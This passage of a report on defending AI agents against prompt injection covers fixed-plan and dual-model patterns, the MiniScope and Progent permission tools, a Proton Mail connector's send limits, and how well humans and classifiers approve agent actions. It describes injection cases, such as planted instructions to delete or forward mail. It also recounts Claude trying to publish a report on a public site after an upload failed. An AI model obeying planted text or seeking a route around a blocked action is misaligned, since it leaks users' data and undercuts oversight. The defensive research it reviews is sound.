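| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need documents read together |
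| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through a model without tools | Decisions that depend on the text's wording |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that makes the tool calls, as in CaMeL | Steps the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model processes the results | Using the request's wording in the final answer |

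Some of these patterns still leave planted text considerable influence. If a user asks to email today's schedule to their boss, a fixed plan contains one call to read the calendar and one to send the email. A malicious calendar event can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. In map-reduce, a malicious file can affect only its own result. If the task is to find invoices, the file can get itself labeled as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake one.

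A short list of tools isn't necessarily safe either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only find and move files. Planted text could still make it move private files to a public network drive, so the agent also needs limits on which files it can move and where.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little by following a fixed plan, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. A fixed plan suits a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, but it suits a support assistant much less well, because customers' messages determine what the assistant should do next.

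### Software that works out the permissions

Few users could choose the right scopes for every request, so researchers have built software to do it. MiniScope, from Zhu and colleagues, sits between the agent and the services it uses:

1. It reads each service's public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. A scope that allows everything another does, and more, goes above it.
2. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it wants to make.
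3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes before adding the user's real credentials, which the agent never holds.

In the third step, the solver minimises

Σ cost(v) × x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of functions the scope allows. Suppose a plan reads one email and sends another. If a reading scope allows 20 functions, a sending scope 2 and a full-access scope all 79, the solver chooses reading and sending at a cost of 22.

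Zhu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. Deleting requires full access to Gmail, so MiniScope shows the user a request for much broader access than a reply should need, and the user can refuse.

The solver found six real connectors that had more access than they needed. When commercial language models were given the same job, they chose the smallest set of permissions only 70 to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20 to 34% of the time. MiniScope made the agent 1 to 6% slower. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope had to ask for confirmation 18 to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of user. It offers no protection within a scope, so once a user has allowed sending, planted text can make the agent email anyone.

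*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with rules for the details of each tool call, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while changes that add any require approval.

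Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes adding those tools, and the user approves. If one of the recent emails then tricks the model into proposing a tool for sending mail, the solver detects that this would expand the agent's access again, and the user can refuse.

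On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an older model. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions. The attack rates were therefore low mostly because the model writing the rules was seldom fooled, not because permissions can't grow without approval. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

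Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo added permissions, so a person would have had few to review. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's written answers. The AgentDojo tests allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task. A company copying that set-up would first need to check where those tools send their queries.

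### A mail connector built this way

Proton Bridge MCP connects assistants to the email service Proton Mail. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), by the connector's developer, Considus, explains what each protection does and its limits.

The connector marks text from attachments as untrusted, but Considus describes this marking as advice that an assistant may ignore. The stronger protection is a choice of three modes. "Readonly" has no tool that changes mail or files. "Organise" can file, label and draft, but lacks the five tools that send mail. "Full" has every tool. The connector leaves the missing tools off the list it gives the assistant, rather than listing them and refusing to run them, so there is no refusal that planted text could try to get around.

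When sending is on, the connector allows mail to addresses that have appeared in a message's header, such as the sender's or someone's in copy. It refuses an address that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. The assistant can't override this, and a user who wants to allow such an address has to add it to a settings file that the assistant can't reach. This stops a simple attack in which an email contains instructions to forward invoices to an address in its body.

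The rule works as a small provenance label, but anyone who emails the user, including an attacker, appears in a header and so becomes a permitted recipient. The rule therefore can't stop an assistant from putting private information in a reply to an attacker's message. Another rule allows mail to be sent only from the user's own address, which prevents impersonation but doesn't restrict what a message contains.

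Before sending an email, the assistant is supposed to show the user the recipient, subject and text, then set a value confirming that the user agreed. Considus describes this as "a speed bump and not a wall", because a manipulated assistant could set the value without the user's agreement. Saving a draft needs no confirmation, and the user can then check and send it from the mail program.

*Baryon MCP*, on the MCP server directory Glama, describes a Proton connector that has no tool for sending or deleting ordinary mail and can restrict reading to chosen folders. Glama lists another that gets approvals through the user's application, so the model can't supply them.

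These limits apply only to the mail connector. An assistant that reads mail in "readonly" mode can still send data out through web search or a ticket reply if either is turned on.

### What administrators can control

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that ChatGPT's connectors inherit the permissions of the service they connect to. This limits which records an employee's assistant can open, but the assistant can still open everything the employee can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

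ChatGPT therefore has further settings, described in OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, administrators can choose which roles may use a connector, while Business administrators can only switch it on or off for everyone. For many connectors, administrators can also choose which read and write actions to allow and when ChatGPT must ask the user before acting. New connectors are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces and on by default in Business ones.

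ChatGPT administrators can choose whether new actions that developers add to a connector are enabled automatically, enabled only if they are read-only, or left off. Dropbox's connector gained nine read tools and seven write tools in six weeks in 2026. The read-only setting would have enabled only the read tools. That would have kept the new tools from changing files, but a new read tool can still bring in untrusted text or expose more data, so leaving new actions off is safer for a connector with sensitive records.

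Administrators can easily overestimate what these controls cover. Some connectors don't offer them, and the setting for new actions doesn't affect actions that are already on. Restricting a connector's live actions may not restrict what ChatGPT finds in a synced index of the same service. Agents that employees build in ChatGPT follow settings chosen by their builders. For Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, some actions also need approval from whoever manages the company's Microsoft accounts. On Microsoft's approval screen, that person can only accept the whole request or cancel it, so an administrator has to remove unwanted permissions in ChatGPT first.

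Anthropic publishes the names of a connector's tools in Claude's directory. One listing, Anthropic's *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026), warns that Anthropic doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that they will stay the same. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators are to receive an email before the change reaches their organisations. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, administrators can set the approval mode for everyone or turn the automatic check off.

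The Microsoft 365 Copilot controls described earlier (the user's own permissions and the reported options to exclude external messages) limit what Copilot reads. They don't determine what happens when a connector gains a new way to write.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode combines several restrictions in one setting. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that OpenAI first offered it to enterprise plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal and self-serve business accounts in early June. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns it to people through a role, and its limits override access granted by other roles. Someone with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat.

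Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every connector in a managed workspace. OpenAI rates even read actions in trusted connectors as medium risk, since they can still supply the data an attacker wants. OpenAI also warns that data could leak through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", so administrators still have to review which connectors are enabled together.

### How carefully people approve

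The Rule of Two, MiniScope and Progent all rely on a person to approve risky steps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, finds that the commercial agents depend heavily on users' approval. It warns that frequent requests lead people to ignore them or grant too much access.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on user approvals, all from Claude Code. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

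To measure attention to approval requests directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

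The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. The rate could be better for connectors, because an email with a visible recipient is easier to judge than a command. Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, since it was announcing an automatic replacement for manual approval.

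*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files in actual use and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge it; some reports involved both. The sample includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval works.

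A careful user may not have enough information to decide either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes requests that offer only a choice of whether to allow an action, which leaves users essentially guessing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. An email to a supplier can look routine if the user isn't told that its figures came from a confidential file and that a stranger's message prompted it.

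Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to review each tool call. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the commands it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

The evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection is less clear. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 attacks against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models accounted for nearly all the resistance. The attacks were also written for an earlier Claude model and did not adapt to auto mode. In a different test, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

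Blocking one action may also lead an agent to try another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for a different route when a user denies permission. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before auto mode stopped it. Auto mode would not have needed to step in if Claude had no tool for publishing to outside sites.

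Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' declining attention suggests that requests for review should be rare. A company that wants employees to check every email its assistant sends to an outsider will probably get more careful checks if the assistant seldom asks them to review anything else.
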